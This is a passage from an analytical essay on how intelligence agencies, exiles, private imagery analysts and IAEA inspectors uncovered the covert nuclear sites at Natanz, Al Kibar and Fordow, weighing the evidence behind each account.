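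Secretary of State Colin Powell made two statements in 2003 that seem to conflict. In March, Bellona reported, he said the IAEA was making discoveries in Iran because of information that intelligence had supplied. In August, he said the Iranians had been found doing things "that we didn't know they were doing before" (*Powell Says World Concern over Iran's Nuclear Program Rising*, 2003). Both can be true if American agencies knew about the halls at Natanz but not about everything Iran had done elsewhere, or how far its engineers had got.

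All these statements came after the press conference, many of the speakers were anonymous, and none produced a dated document. Lewis concedes that we can't be certain until the records are declassified. But Hibbs had details that the exiles had not given, including the exact coordinates and the staff assigned to check them, and he published them before anyone at the CIA needed to answer Kay. Washington more likely than not knew about the site first.

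### The informant in the Khan network

A human source may have come before the satellites and purchasing records that Hibbs's account seems to credit. Iran had obtained its centrifuge technology from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and Albright doubts that Iran could have developed a centrifuge program otherwise. In 2006 the journalist Ron Suskind reported in *The One Percent Doctrine* that American intelligence had recruited a member of the network, Urs Tinner, in the 1990s and left him in place to identify Khan's customers. Lewis calls this "the last piece of the puzzle." Tenet had already said in his 2004 speech that American spies had penetrated the network, without naming anyone.

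A supplier could know that Iran was buying centrifuge parts, and perhaps how many, but not necessarily where Iran planned to install them. Lewis does not claim that Tinner ever named Natanz. It is plausible that American analysts learned of Iran's centrifuge program from an informant, or from shipments he helped to trace, and then found two enormous holes in the desert that could house it. The "procurement information" in Hibbs's article might even be a discreet name for what Tinner supplied. That is a guess, but it is hard to tell what purchasing records and human sources each contributed when the published account comes from officials protecting both.

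On this reading, the United States was alerted to the program at least partly by a human source and found the location through imagery. The exiles gave it neither the tip nor the location.

### How private analysts identified the plant

The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a small Washington research group led by Albright, had no reconnaissance satellites. It used the exiles' rough directions to search the archive of DigitalGlobe, a commercial satellite imagery company, and found a picture of Natanz taken on 16 September 2002. On 12 December, CNN broadcast the pictures of Natanz and Arak, and Albright and Hinderstein published *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* (2002), in which they judged that Natanz was most likely a gas centrifuge plant and unlikely to be a fuel fabrication plant. Lewis credits Corey Hinderstein, speaking on CNN, with being the first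 to publicly identify Natanz as a centrifuge facility.

In December the two analysts gave only "the nature of the buildings" as their reason. Three months later, in *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz*, Albright and Hinderstein (2003) described the features in detail and compared the first picture with a second from February 2003. They measured two halls below ground level, each about 190 by 170 metres. Together the halls covered more than 60,000 square metres, about six times the floor area that the National Academies estimate for a centrifuge plant making ten weapons' worth of uranium a year. The September picture showed the halls still open to the sky, with very thick walls and a road sloping down into the excavation. By February builders had roofed most of a smaller service building beside the halls, and the road seemed to disappear underground. The shape of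 the entrance tunnel would protect the plant from a direct hit by a bomb.

Six large buildings stood above ground inside a security fence, with no skylights or exhausts in their roofs. Each had a single entrance in a bulge on one side, and each pair had its own air-conditioning system. Albright and Hinderstein took these buildings to be for centrifuge assembly, testing and a small pilot plant.

No single feature proves that the site was for enrichment. A government might also bury and fence a missile factory or a command post, and analysts had misjudged Iraq's plant at Tarmiya despite having good pictures of it. The size of the halls and the sealed workshops beside them suit centrifuges well, but mainly someone who already suspected a nuclear site would notice this, and the exiles had supplied that suspicion. Albright and Hinderstein also relied on unidentified "other sources," some of them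 confidential. According to Hibbs, the United States had briefed a group of nuclear exporting countries about the suspected plant in October, so by December many officials could have told the pair what it was. The March analysis had another advantage because IAEA officials had been inside the surface buildings by then.

The pictures were more useful for estimating capacity. The analysts allowed roughly one square metre of floor for each centrifuge, which gave a crude estimate of about 50,000 machines, though they thought substantially more could fit. They assumed that each could do up to 5 separative work units a year (the industry's measure of enrichment effort), or 250,000 units for the whole plant. Iran said it wanted 6,000 megawatts of nuclear power stations, which would need about 600,000 units a year for their fuel. The plant was large enough to make sense for a civil program and far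 larger than a weapons program required. But the same machines could also enrich uranium for weapons, and about 10,000 units a year, or 4 percent of the estimated capacity, would make enough highly enriched uranium for three.

The estimate held up well. Four years later, Albright calculated that the halls could hold 50,000 to 53,000 centrifuges, based on Iran's own layout, which arranged them in groups of about 3,000.

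### What the inspectors found in February 2003

State Department spokesman Richard Boucher responded to the broadcast by saying that Iran had "clearly intended to harden and bury that facility." An Iranian government spokesman replied that Natanz was not underground at all, but the pictures showed this was false.

ElBaradei had hoped to visit that same week, but Iran put him off until February. Some of his staff were nervous about what he would find. In *More on NCRI and Iran* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006), Kerr quotes a Vienna official who had told Hibbs that the buildings might be empty and wondered what ElBaradei could then say to the world. The officials also believed that an enrichment plant there could not operate for some years.

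The team reached Natanz on 21 February. The underground halls contained no centrifuges, as the official had said. But in the pilot plant on the surface, the team found about 160 centrifuges linked in a cascade, which enriches uranium in steps, and parts for about 1,000 more. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Update 2003* (2003) gives a less precise count of over 100 centrifuge casings. By either count, the visit confirmed that Natanz was a centrifuge plant, six months after the exiles had described it as a different kind of facility.

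A State Department official told Kerr the following month that the advanced state of the work had "taken aback" the IAEA. American agencies may not have known how far Iran had progressed, or they may have known and not told the inspectors. Neither possibility is surprising. Satellite images had shown the concrete going in, but the machines were in buildings without windows in the roof, so somebody had to go inside to count them.

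Iran insisted that it had broken no rule. It still applied an older form of its safeguards agreement, which required it to report a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran said no uranium had been through the centrifuges, and the visitors saw none in the machines at Natanz. The Carnegie Endowment accepted that, if this was true, the secrecy alone did not violate Iran's treaty commitments. Iran gave up its position on reporting new plants during the visit. According to Dawn's *Iran refuses to allow nuclear inspections*, it promised to tell the IAEA about new sites as soon as it decided to build them. The IAEA later found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over what it had failed to report.

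### Where the exiles got their information

The group says its information came from a network inside Iran. Jafarzadeh credited research by one of the council's committees and the "Command Headquarters Inside Iran" of the People's Mojahedin. The group has made similar claims ever since, including in January 2026, when the National Council of Resistance of Iran's *NCRI to Reveal New Information on Iran Regime's Terror Network* (2026) attributed its information to a network within the country. The group would say this whether or not it was true, so the attribution is weak evidence.

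Better support comes from Hassan Rouhani, an enemy of the group. As Iran's chief nuclear negotiator, he told a council of senior officials how Natanz had come to light. An Iranian journal published the speech, Rohani's *Beyond the Challenges Facing Iran and the IAEA Concerning the Nuclear Dossier* (2005), and Kerr quotes the passage on Natanz. Rouhani said that members of the exile group had moved around the area, got close to the site, taken photographs and obtained information from people by telephone. He also said that one or two employees of Iran's atomic energy organization had spied for other countries and had photographed the excavation and later stages of construction. According to him, Western governments had also used satellites, and the exiles were one of several channels.

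Rouhani had reasons to blame traitors, since otherwise he would have had to admit that Iran had dug two huge holes in open country, where satellites could see them. But his claim is somewhat more credible because he was speaking to officials and the Iranian government usually did not want to make the exiles look capable. If he was right about the employees, foreign governments had human sources at the site who do not appear in the American accounts. He does not say whether those spies came before or after the satellite pictures.

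The rival explanation is that a government leaked the information to the exiles. Lewis thinks someone leaked it at about the time the United States briefed the IAEA, and regards the error about fuel as a sign of second-hand knowledge. The Christian Science Monitor reports that it is "widely believed" that Israeli intelligence supplied the evidence, but does not say who believes this or why. A former Pentagon official, in the Middle East Forum's *The Incredible Disappearing Mujahidin al-Khalq*, thinks the group's announcements are probably an outlet for foreign intelligence services, most likely Israel's or Saudi Arabia's, though he is writing mainly about later announcements. A leak would have let a government expose Natanz without revealing how it knew about the site.

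The theory is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin and consists mostly of the closeness of two dates. The supposed mistake does not support it. A foreign service that knew the site was for enrichment would have had good reason to say so, because enrichment was alarming. A construction worker or a clerk in Kashan might well have heard only that the building had something to do with nuclear fuel.

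The content of the August disclosure also looks more like local knowledge. No satellite could have recorded the quarrel with the governor's office or the visitor whom the guards turned away. Intercepted telephone calls could have revealed both, so a leak remains possible. The fuller December disclosure describes two halls about 8 metres underground, each covering nearly 2.5 hectares and protected by 2.5 metres of concrete. The exiles' figure for the area was roughly a quarter below the 3.2 hectares or so that ISIS later measured for each hall, which suggests that they had not simply copied it from the September picture. They could have got it from a builder, or from a government that had talked to one.

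Given Rouhani's account and the gossip, the better-supported explanation for the August 2002 disclosure is that the group had a real network inside Iran. This evidence does not rule out outside help, since the group could have received a tip and then sent its own people to look.

### The watch factory and the Kolahdouz complex

The Natanz disclosure won the exile group an audience, which it often used to make further claims. On 20 February 2003, the day before the inspectors reached Natanz, the group gave reporters directions to what it called an enrichment project at Ab-Ali, near Tehran. Baragona (2003), reporting for Voice of America, quotes the group's representative as saying that Iran had registered the site as a watch factory.

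According to Reuters (2003), the group said in July that Iran had set up another secret site, in the Kolahdouz complex west of the capital, where it planned to perfect its enrichment technology under the defense ministry's supervision. IAEA inspectors visited three locations in the complex and saw no work that they could link directly to enrichment. They also took environmental samples, which showed no sign of nuclear material.

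This does not quite prove that no nuclear work had taken place at Kolahdouz. Testing centrifuges without uranium would have left no traces of it to find, and Iran could have removed equipment before the inspectors arrived, as Iraq had done in 1991. The enrichment work the group described was also still only planned. But the group had said that a section of the complex already belonged to the nuclear program, and neither the visits nor the samples supported that. An IAEA official told Kerr in April 2005 that none of the group's reports since Natanz and Arak had led the agency to a "smoking gun."

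The group also made wilder claims. Iran Watch's *Iran's Clandestine Nuclear Projects* reproduces a paper in which the group says that Iran bought four nuclear warheads from Kazakhstan in the early 1990s but could not get them home. No public evidence has confirmed this. The former Pentagon official writes that the group's representatives used to offer forged documents around Washington, and that he and his colleagues intercepted several. He clearly dislikes the group but acknowledges that it was the first to expose Natanz publicly.

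The exile group's success with Natanz does not make it a reliable source. It could sometimes get specific, accurate information, but it was just as specific about Kolahdouz, where it was apparently wrong. A street address or a director's name is therefore a reason to check a claim from this group, but not enough reason to believe it. The engineer who fled Iraq in 1991 was reliable about the part of the program he had seen. Outsiders cannot judge the exiles' claims this way because the group does not reveal who saw what.

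### What the disclosure changed

The press conference had large political effects. In September, at the IAEA's annual conference, ElBaradei asked the head of Iran's atomic energy organization about Natanz, and Iran officially told the agency that it was building new fuel facilities. According to The New York Review of Books, the exiles' disclosures contributed to the pressure that led Iran to accept the Additional Protocol and suspend enrichment. In The Iran Primer's *Rouhani in his own words*, Rouhani says that if Iran had announced Natanz from the start, its problems would have been far smaller or would not have existed.

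The IAEA might have confronted Iran even without the exiles' disclosure, since it probably had the coordinates and could buy its own pictures. But it had apparently held the coordinates for weeks without saying anything publicly, and Iran could have delayed a private inquiry more easily than a public one. The exiles also made the ISIS analysis possible, because Albright and Hinderstein found their picture by following the directions to Deh-Zireh. Without those directions, independent analysts would have had no reason to look at that stretch of highway in an archive covering all of Iran.

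The disclosure probably told American intelligence little new about Natanz. It may have added some names and companies, though the officials who spoke to *Newsweek* denied even that. The exiles drew public attention to the site and gave its approximate location, ISIS identified it with the help of a picture and unnamed sources, and the inspectors confirmed the identification.

Natanz was also unusually easy to find from above because Iran built it on an industrial scale. Albright told Congress in 2007 that intelligence agencies would have only a remote chance of detecting a secret Iranian centrifuge plant without "a stroke of luck or excellent human intelligence." He had in mind a much smaller plant than Natanz, and the one Iran dug into a mountain at Fordow was built for fewer than a tenth as many centrifuges as Natanz.

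## Al Kibar, Syria, 2007

From 2001, Syria secretly built a reactor to produce plutonium beside the Euphrates, near Al Kibar in the eastern desert. Israeli aircraft destroyed it early on 6 September 2007, when it was nearly finished but had never run. American analysts had already noticed the building on satellite images, but they could not tell what it was for until they saw photographs of the inside, which Israeli agents had apparently copied from a Syrian official's computer.

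### A reactor inside a plain box

Seven months after the strike, American intelligence officials described the reactor to reporters as gas-cooled and graphite-moderated (*Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor*, 2008). This type runs on natural uranium, so Syria did not need an enrichment plant. Graphite slows the neutrons so that the small share of uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction, and carbon dioxide carries heat from the core to heat exchangers, where it passes to water. At Al Kibar, pumps would have sent water from the Euphrates up a canyon to an underground tank and then through the heat exchangers, and a second pipeline would have returned the heated water to the river.

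According to the officials, only North Korea had built such reactors in the previous 35 years. American satellites had photographed its plutonium reactor at Yongbyon for decades, and Al Kibar's main hall at first had much the same recognizable profile. The Syrians then hid the resemblance with thin curtain walls and a light false roof. Israeli intelligence nicknamed the result "the Cube."

The canyon hid the building from most directions, and an earth mound blocked the view from the canyon floor. Syria put no anti-aircraft missiles nearby, just as Iraq had left Tarmiya undefended. The reactor never ran, so satellites had no heat to detect.

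### From the contacts to the building

American officials traced the project to about 1997, when people from North Korea's nuclear organizations began dealing with senior Syrians. They recognized this only after receiving information in 2001 that helped them make sense of older reports. By 2003 analysts judged from who was taking part that the dealings were probably nuclear, but they did not know what the two countries were building or where. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in the Deir ez-Zor region. They searched images of the region and found a large, unidentified building near the river.

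Analysts therefore located the site in imagery, but they knew which region to search from another source, which the officials would not name. Archived imagery helped little because the only good older pictures showed the building with its exterior already complete. The building had no heavy power supply, no large ventilation system and, most importantly, no visible cooling system.

Israel followed a similar path. Amos Yadlin, who headed its military intelligence at the time, and David Siman-Tov describe it in *The Attack on the Nuclear Reactor in Syria*, published in 2018 by INSS, an Israeli research institute. A team set up to consider whether any neighboring country had a nuclear program raised the possibility of a plutonium reactor near the Euphrates. Israeli intelligence spotted a suspicious building only afterwards. Yadlin and Siman-Tov do not explain why the team thought of the Euphrates.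 In *The Destruction of Al-Kibar* (2019), Oleson traces the concern to December 2003, when Israel was surprised to learn that Libya had a nuclear program. Two months later, analysts at Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reported that Syria had one too, but their director, Meir Dagan, was skeptical.

Oleson also repeats two claims from the German magazine *Der Spiegel* about earlier clues. The first is that in spring 2004 the US National Security Agency noticed frequent telephone calls between the North Korean capital and Al Kibar. This is hard to reconcile with the official account, because American agencies would hardly have needed to search a whole region later if they had known the name Al Kibar in 2004. The calls would also have been out of character for Mohammed Suleiman, the Syrian general who, by Israeli accounts, ran the project. Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets*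 (2026), which summarizes a book by the journalist Ronen Bergman, reports that Suleiman distrusted electronic communications and had motorcycle couriers carry sensitive messages on paper in wax-sealed envelopes.

The second claim is that Ali Reza Askari, a former Iranian deputy defense minister, confirmed that Syria had a nuclear weapons program with North Korean help and Iranian money. Askari disappeared in the winter of 2006–07 and apparently defected to the United States. If he did confirm this, he was a human source, but a late one, because analysts already had pictures of the building. Oleson does not suggest that Askari knew where it was or had been inside.

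No Syrian worker appears in these accounts as an informant. A former director at a Syrian research center involved in the project told the broadcaster Al Sharq in 2026 that staff went to the site for narrow technical jobs and learned nothing beyond their own fields. That may explain why no informants appear, though some may remain secret.

### The photographs from inside

The dozens of photographs showed the building at several stages of construction. One showed the reactor vessel's steel liner, wrapped in small pipes for cooling water, before workers installed it. Another showed the top of the vessel before workers poured concrete around the vertical tubes for control rods and fuel. The tubes formed a pattern like Yongbyon's.

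American officials said only that they had "acquired" the pictures in the spring of 2007. A 2012 *New Yorker* article by the analyst David Makovsky gives the best-known account of how Israel got them. According to the article, Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, was in Vienna in early March 2007 for a meeting of the IAEA's Board. Mossad agents entered the place where he was staying, copied material from his computer in less than an hour and left no trace. Dagan took the results to Prime Minister Ehud Olmert on 8 March.

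Other accounts place the theft in London. In *Der Spiegel*'s version, Othman was again the target. In a 2012 book by Michael Bar-Zohar and Nissim Mishal, agents entered the hotel room of a senior Syrian official, possibly Suleiman, in July 2007 and installed software that let them copy his files remotely. A July operation could not have produced the photographs, because the Americans had them by spring. There may have been two operations that later writers confused. Yadlin and Siman-Tov refer to Mossad operations "in Europe" without naming a city.

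The Vienna account fits the other dates best. Othman had a reason to be in the city, and the CIA, the American foreign intelligence agency, began intensive work on the site in April. But it still rests on what unnamed people told a journalist years later. (Oleson's summary has its own slip: it puts a briefing for the American defense secretary on 18 April "ten days" after the one on 8 March.)

If the Vienna account is right, no insider chose to tell anyone about the reactor. Othman's only part was to carry the photographs abroad, so they belong with stolen documents, although an intelligence service might well call a burglary by its own agents human intelligence. The distinction matters because a careful government can screen its staff for loyalty and still lose its secrets through one official's laptop.

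In August 2026, however, Yadlin told Al Sharq that Israel had known very little in 2006, "5 or 6 out of 100," and had then carried out "an operation with a Syrian scientist" that produced pictures from inside the reactor. "With" could mean that the scientist helped, in which case a human source identified Al Kibar, or it could loosely describe a theft from him. The published evidence favors theft, but not strongly enough to rule out a willing helper whom Israel wanted to protect.

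### How the Americans checked the pictures

The photographs needed checking because they came from a foreign government with a strong interest in the outcome. American agencies had also been wrong about Iraq's weapons a few years before. According to Makovsky, President Bush told his intelligence chiefs, "Gotta be secret, and gotta be sure."

The analysts first had to establish that the photographs showed the building on the satellite images. They compared the windows, doors and holes in the walls, and everything matched. In one sequence they followed a crawlspace inside the reactor hall to a wall, a window and a ventilation duct, then found the duct coming out of the same window on an overhead image. They also built a 3D computer model of the interior from the photographs.

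The analysts then considered what else the building might be. For each hypothesis, they listed the evidence inconsistent with it, as CIA director Michael Hayden explained in a speech that Jeffrey Lewis reproduces in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008). This guards against the common error of counting evidence as support for a favored theory when it also fits rival theories.

One rival explanation was a conventional power plant, but the site had no turbines or fuel storage. Another was a water-treatment or irrigation works, but no pipes carried water from the site to users. The officials also asked whether it might be a reactor for electricity or research, but it had no power lines or switching equipment, and Syria's declared facilities were better suited to research. Hayden said the reactor hypothesis was the hardest to refute. A separate team assigned to challenge the conclusion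 decided that the building was either a nuclear reactor or a fake one.

The analysts also considered whether North Korea was building the reactor for itself, to replace the one at Yongbyon that it had promised to shut down. They concluded that the reactor was for Syria and that North Korea's motive was cash. The officials did not give reporters the evidence for this conclusion, so it is harder to assess than the rest.

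In April 2008 the officials said they had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had long cooperated on nuclear matters. Their confidence that North Koreans were helping to build this reactor was medium at the time of the strike, and rose when they saw what North Koreans did afterwards. They had low confidence that the plutonium was for weapons.

Several reporters took the last point as an admission of doubt. The officials replied that they did believe Syria wanted weapons, because they could think of no other use for the reactor. They said their confidence was low because they had found no other parts of a weapons program.

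### Whether the cooling pipes would have been enough

Hayden acknowledged that a report from a foreign partner first identified the building as a reactor like North Korea's. But he said his agency would soon have reached the same conclusion without the report. He argued that the building already looked suspicious in imagery, and that there would have been "little doubt" once Syria laid pipes for a massive cooling system to the Euphrates in the spring of 2007.

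Analysts had found no cooling system in the earlier images, which was the main reason the building did not look like a reactor. The water pipes removed that objection when they appeared. Few buildings need that much water but have no power lines, and the analysts would also have interpreted the pipes in light of years of reports about North Korean nuclear officials in Syria.

But pipes to a river can serve other purposes. After the strike, Syria began connecting the same pumps to a water-treatment plant a few kilometres away, apparently as a cover story. Before the strike, analysts could reject water treatment as an explanation because they saw no pipes leading out to customers. The absence of such pipes was weaker evidence in the spring, when Syria might not have laid them yet. Oleson lists satellite pictures of a cooling station beside the river among the evidence that had left many questions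 open before the Vienna operation, though he doesn't date the pictures.

If the analysts had waited for the complete system, their governments would also have had very little time to act before the reactor was running. Officials said the pipeline and pump house looked complete only in early August, about a month before the strike. From then on, they had to assume that Syria could start the reactor at any moment, although weeks or months of testing were likely.

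Hayden could not know how his analysts would have interpreted the pipes without the photographs, because they already had them. He was also praising his own agency, and Lewis says he is "inherently suspicious" of such accounts. Without the photographs, the United States would probably still have strongly suspected a reactor by August. It probably would not have had the same high confidence, because so much of the analysts' case depended on seeing inside the building. If Syria had started the reactor, its heat would have supported the suspicion, but by then bombing it could have released radioactive material.

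Attempts to get evidence on the ground seem to have failed. In June 2007 Israeli commandos got within a mile of the site to take photographs and collect soil. According to *Der Spiegel*, the Syrians discovered the commandos, who returned without convincing evidence.

### What outsiders could tell from commercial pictures

The public had no reason to look at Al Kibar until Israel bombed it. Private analysts could then examine commercial satellite pictures taken shortly before the strike. Al-bab's *UN agency accuses former Syrian regime of covert nuclear activities* (2026) describes the pictures as showing a large square building that could hold a reactor, a smaller building nearby and several vehicles. What looked like a pumping station stood on the river bank less than a kilometre away. The main building was about the same size as North Korea's reactor building.

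These pictures made a reactor plausible but did not prove that the building was one. The Syrians had already enclosed it, and the false walls hid the features a specialist would look for. At Natanz, Albright and Hinderstein had found a picture taken while the halls were still open to the sky. Lewis, who called the Al Kibar building the "Box on the Euphrates," was still waiting for proof in April 2008, when newspapers reported that the CIA would show Congress photographs of a reactor core. He wrote "Well, finally, some evidence" in Arms Control Wonk's *First Evidence BoE Was a Reactor* (2008).

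Outsiders could also see that Syria cleared the ruins quickly. It set off a massive demolition charge on 10 October 2007, covered the site with earth by the end of the month and later put up a new metal building there. The cleanup suggested that Syria had something to hide, but a government might do the same with the ruins of a secret missile factory.

American officials learned more from the demolition, which stripped away the light outer walls and left the heavy reinforced concrete standing, including the reactor vessel and the shielded rooms for heat exchangers. The positions of these structures matched the computer model that analysts had made from the photographs. A forger would have had to predict them, so the match is probably the best evidence that the photographs were genuine. But the public had to rely on the officials' presentation of the match.

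### The case against a reactor

Syria denied throughout that the building was a reactor. President Bashar al-Assad told the BBC that it was an unfinished military building with no air defenses, and that there had been no radiation and no emergency plans after the attack. These details are weak evidence that it was not a reactor. According to the Americans, Syria had not yet loaded any fuel, so bombing the reactor would not have spread radioactive material, and air defenses would have drawn attention to a building that Syria wanted to keep secret.

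A better objection was that parts of the program were missing. The Washington Times (2008) reported that neither American officials nor independent analysts had found a reprocessing plant at the site. Reporters at the April briefing also asked where the uranium fuel would come from, and the officials had nothing they could share. One official conceded that the reactor made no sense without reprocessing. But these gaps cast more doubt on Syria's readiness to make weapons than on whether it had built a reactor, and a state could build the reprocessing plant later or elsewhere.

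Critics also questioned North Korea's role. The design resembled Calder Hall, an early British reactor whose technology had long been available. Democracy Now!'s *Admin Shares Intel on Alleged Syrian Nuke Site* (2008) pointed out that the one published photograph of a Syrian and a North Korean official together did not seem to have been taken at Al Kibar. U.S. officials replied that the North Korean ran Yongbyon's fuel plant and that the car behind the two men had Syrian license plates. That shows the men met in Syria, but not what they discussed. Lewis accepted that North Koreans were involved, but wondered whether Syria could have done more of the work itself than Washington assumed.

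Syria let IAEA inspectors visit the site for one day in June 2008, after the cleanup, and they found particles of processed uranium. Syria said the particles came from Israeli munitions, but the IAEA replied that the particles' chemical composition did not fit that explanation. Othman said that three particles from the desert could not show there had been a reactor, and *Syria Dismisses IAEA Report, Says Probe Should End* adds that inspectors could have carried the particles in on their clothes or equipment. In 2009 the inspectors also reported finding graphite, which Othman denied.

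Othman was right that a few uranium particles prove little, and an unfuelled reactor might leave none. But the particles were only a small part of the case, and Syria made them harder to interpret by burying the site and refusing further visits. The Taipei Times (2010) reported in June that Syria was still blocking access to Al Kibar and to three military sites the IAEA had asked to see.

### What inspectors found after Assad

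In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared, and it restated this finding in a later report (IAEA, 2025). Its Board found Syria in breach of its obligations in 2011 and referred it to the Security Council. The investigation then made almost no progress for more than a decade.

Shortly before Assad fell in December 2024, his government allowed inspectors to take new samples. Shetty (2025) quotes IAEA head Rafael Grossi as saying that the uranium particles found in them came from one of three locations other than Al Kibar, though some news reports say the samples came from Al Kibar itself. Some of the particles were consistent with converting uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, an early step in making fuel. Syria's new government agreed in June 2025 to give inspectors unrestricted access, according to *IAEA Gains Access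 to Former Syrian Nuclear Sites* (Kroepke, 2025).

In a letter dated 17 July 2026, the new government told the IAEA about an undeclared site holding nuclear material that inspectors had never seen (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). The inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods and the rest scrap and waste. American officials had told Axios that the material was yellowcake, the powder that mills produce from uranium ore.

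The IAEA's report of 1 September confirmed that Syria had been building a reactor at Al Kibar and had made its fuel at a plant elsewhere in the country, according to Murphy (2026), in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*. Excavators had uncovered cooling equipment "consistent with" a reactor, as the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) quotes the report. Other plants need cooling too, so the equipment alone would not prove there was a reactor, but 55 tonnes of finished fuel rods are much harder to explain without one.

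The report also answers part of the objection about the missing plants, since it identifies the fuel plant and links another location to "planned reprocessing activities." It does not say that Syria ever separated plutonium. Grossi said the reactor was almost complete and of a type that is very efficient at making weapons material, but he cautioned that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged" (Murphy, 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*). The American officials' low confidence about weapons fairly reflected what they could prove in 2008. Even now, the evidence that the reactor was meant for weapons comes mainly from its design and Syria's secrecy.

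The IAEA's Board voted unanimously on 9 September 2026 to end the investigation (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe*). Albright's institute, ISIS, said the new findings had not revealed the full scope of the reactor and reprocessing project, or of North Korea's part in it. Grossi said nobody had yet assigned him to investigate the North Korean connection further (Zappei and Colborne, 2026, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*).

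## Fordow, 2009

Fordow is a uranium enrichment plant that Iran built inside a mountain about 20 kilometres north of Qom, on a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Barack Obama, Nicolas Sarkozy of France and the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, announced its existence at a summit in Pittsburgh on 25 September 2009. Four days earlier, Iran had told the IAEA that it was building a new enrichment plant, without saying where. American intelligence agencies had by then been watching the mountain for about three years. They could see that Iran was building something there, but took much longer to be sure what it was. The three governments have never explained how they found out.

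### A hall under a mountain

Overhead pictures of a tunnel show its entrance, the road to it and the rock dumped outside, but not the rooms inside. Fordow's halls, unlike those at Natanz, were never open to the sky.

A small centrifuge plant also needs little space or power. Fordow was meant to hold about 3,000 centrifuges, compared with 54,000 at Natanz. They would fit on less than half a football pitch at the one square metre per machine that Albright and Hinderstein had allowed for Natanz. Scaling down the National Academies' estimate gives a power demand of around 90 kilowatts. Iran's early machines may have needed more, but one of the 132 transformers at Tarmiya could have supplied ten times that estimate.

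The Iranian military also had "hundreds" of tunnel sites, according to Paul Brannan, an analyst at ISIS quoted in Global Issues' *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009). A fence and guards were weak evidence of a nuclear site, because an ammunition store on a military base would have them too.

### The dated pictures

After the announcement, ISIS collected commercial satellite images of the site. Brannan used them in *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date* to place the start of work on the enrichment plant between January 2006 and June 2007. With a further image, Brannan (2009) narrowed that period to one year in *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date*.

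| Date of picture | What it shows |
|---|---|
| February 2000 | No tunnel entrances |
| 6 June 2004 | Two covered tunnel entrances and a pile of excavated earth |
| 24 March 2005 | The same, with little sign of progress |
| 30 January 2006 | Little change |
| 10 June 2006 | No construction activity |
| 17 or 19 June 2007 (the two notes differ) | Large amounts of building material beside the entrances and at a work area nearby, and possibly a cement store |
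| January 2009 | Much more construction and digging |
| 27 September 2009 | Construction continuing, with covers over the new excavation and the two original entrances |

The 2004 and 2005 pictures were on Google Earth, so anyone could have looked at the tunnels years before the announcement. Even afterward, Brannan thought the early entrances probably had nothing to do with enrichment. He suggested that Iran's atomic energy organization later picked this tunnel from the many already available and enlarged it into a centrifuge hall.

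The IAEA had also bought images. UPI (2009) quotes the agency's report as dating construction to between 2002 and 2004, and then continuously from 2006. That fits Brannan's series if work resumed after 10 June 2006. Iran told the agency that work on the enrichment plant began later, in the second half of 2007. It said that it had built "contingency centers" around the country because of the threat of military attack, and had handed this one to its atomic energy organization at that time. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of that organization, gave reporters a date of 2008.

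Brannan pointed out that building materials were already piled up in mid-June 2007, and judged from the quantity that work had started at least several weeks earlier. This makes Iran's date look wrong, though a defender could reply that the army had ordered the cement for a shelter. Overhead imagery can't show who ordered it.

### Why the starting date mattered

On 29 March 2007 Iran told the IAEA that it was withdrawing its 2003 promise to report new plants as soon as it decided to build them. It would return to the older rule, which required notice 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA held that a state could not make this change alone. On Iran's reading, a plant could lawfully stay secret for years only if it was begun after March 2007.

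American officials said that Iran had started work on the plant while it was still bound by the stricter rule on any interpretation. Brannan's pictures cannot prove this, because he places the start between June 2006 and June 2007, and the rule changed during that period. The IAEA's date of 2006 supports the American claim only if the work that resumed that year was for enrichment.

The journalist Gareth Porter argued in Common Dreams (2009) that it was not. He relied on the US intelligence estimate of November 2007, which judged that Iran had probably halted secret enrichment work in 2003 and had probably not restarted it by mid-2007. A source who knew the full classified text told him that it contained no evidence of a second enrichment site. This is good evidence of what most American analysts believed in 2007 but poorer evidence of what Iran was doing, since the analysts may not have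 known. The IAEA avoided this problem by finding that Iran had broken its obligations even if the work had started in late 2007, because Iran told nobody until September 2009.

### What the three governments said

The fullest public account is the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), in which American officials spoke anonymously to reporters in Pittsburgh. They said the search began because inspectors at Natanz would notice if Iran made weapons-grade uranium there, so Iran would need a second, secret plant if it wanted the option of a bomb. American and allied services had spent several years looking for one.

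Leon Panetta, the director of the CIA, told *TIME* that his agency had known about the site for three years, as Ghosh reported in *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure*. The mountain drew attention in 2006, when the CIA noticed, presumably in satellite pictures, that Iran had moved an anti-aircraft battery there. Unlike Iraq at Tarmiya and Syria at Al Kibar, Iran made its site more conspicuous by defending it, although a battery shows only that the owner values a place.

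The U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*, an unclassified set of prepared answers issued on the day of the announcement, states that the United States had been observing the site "for several years." It did not have high confidence that the site was for enrichment until 2009, when an "accumulation of evidence" provided it. The three governments started preparing a joint presentation for the IAEA that summer and delivered it in Vienna on 24 September.

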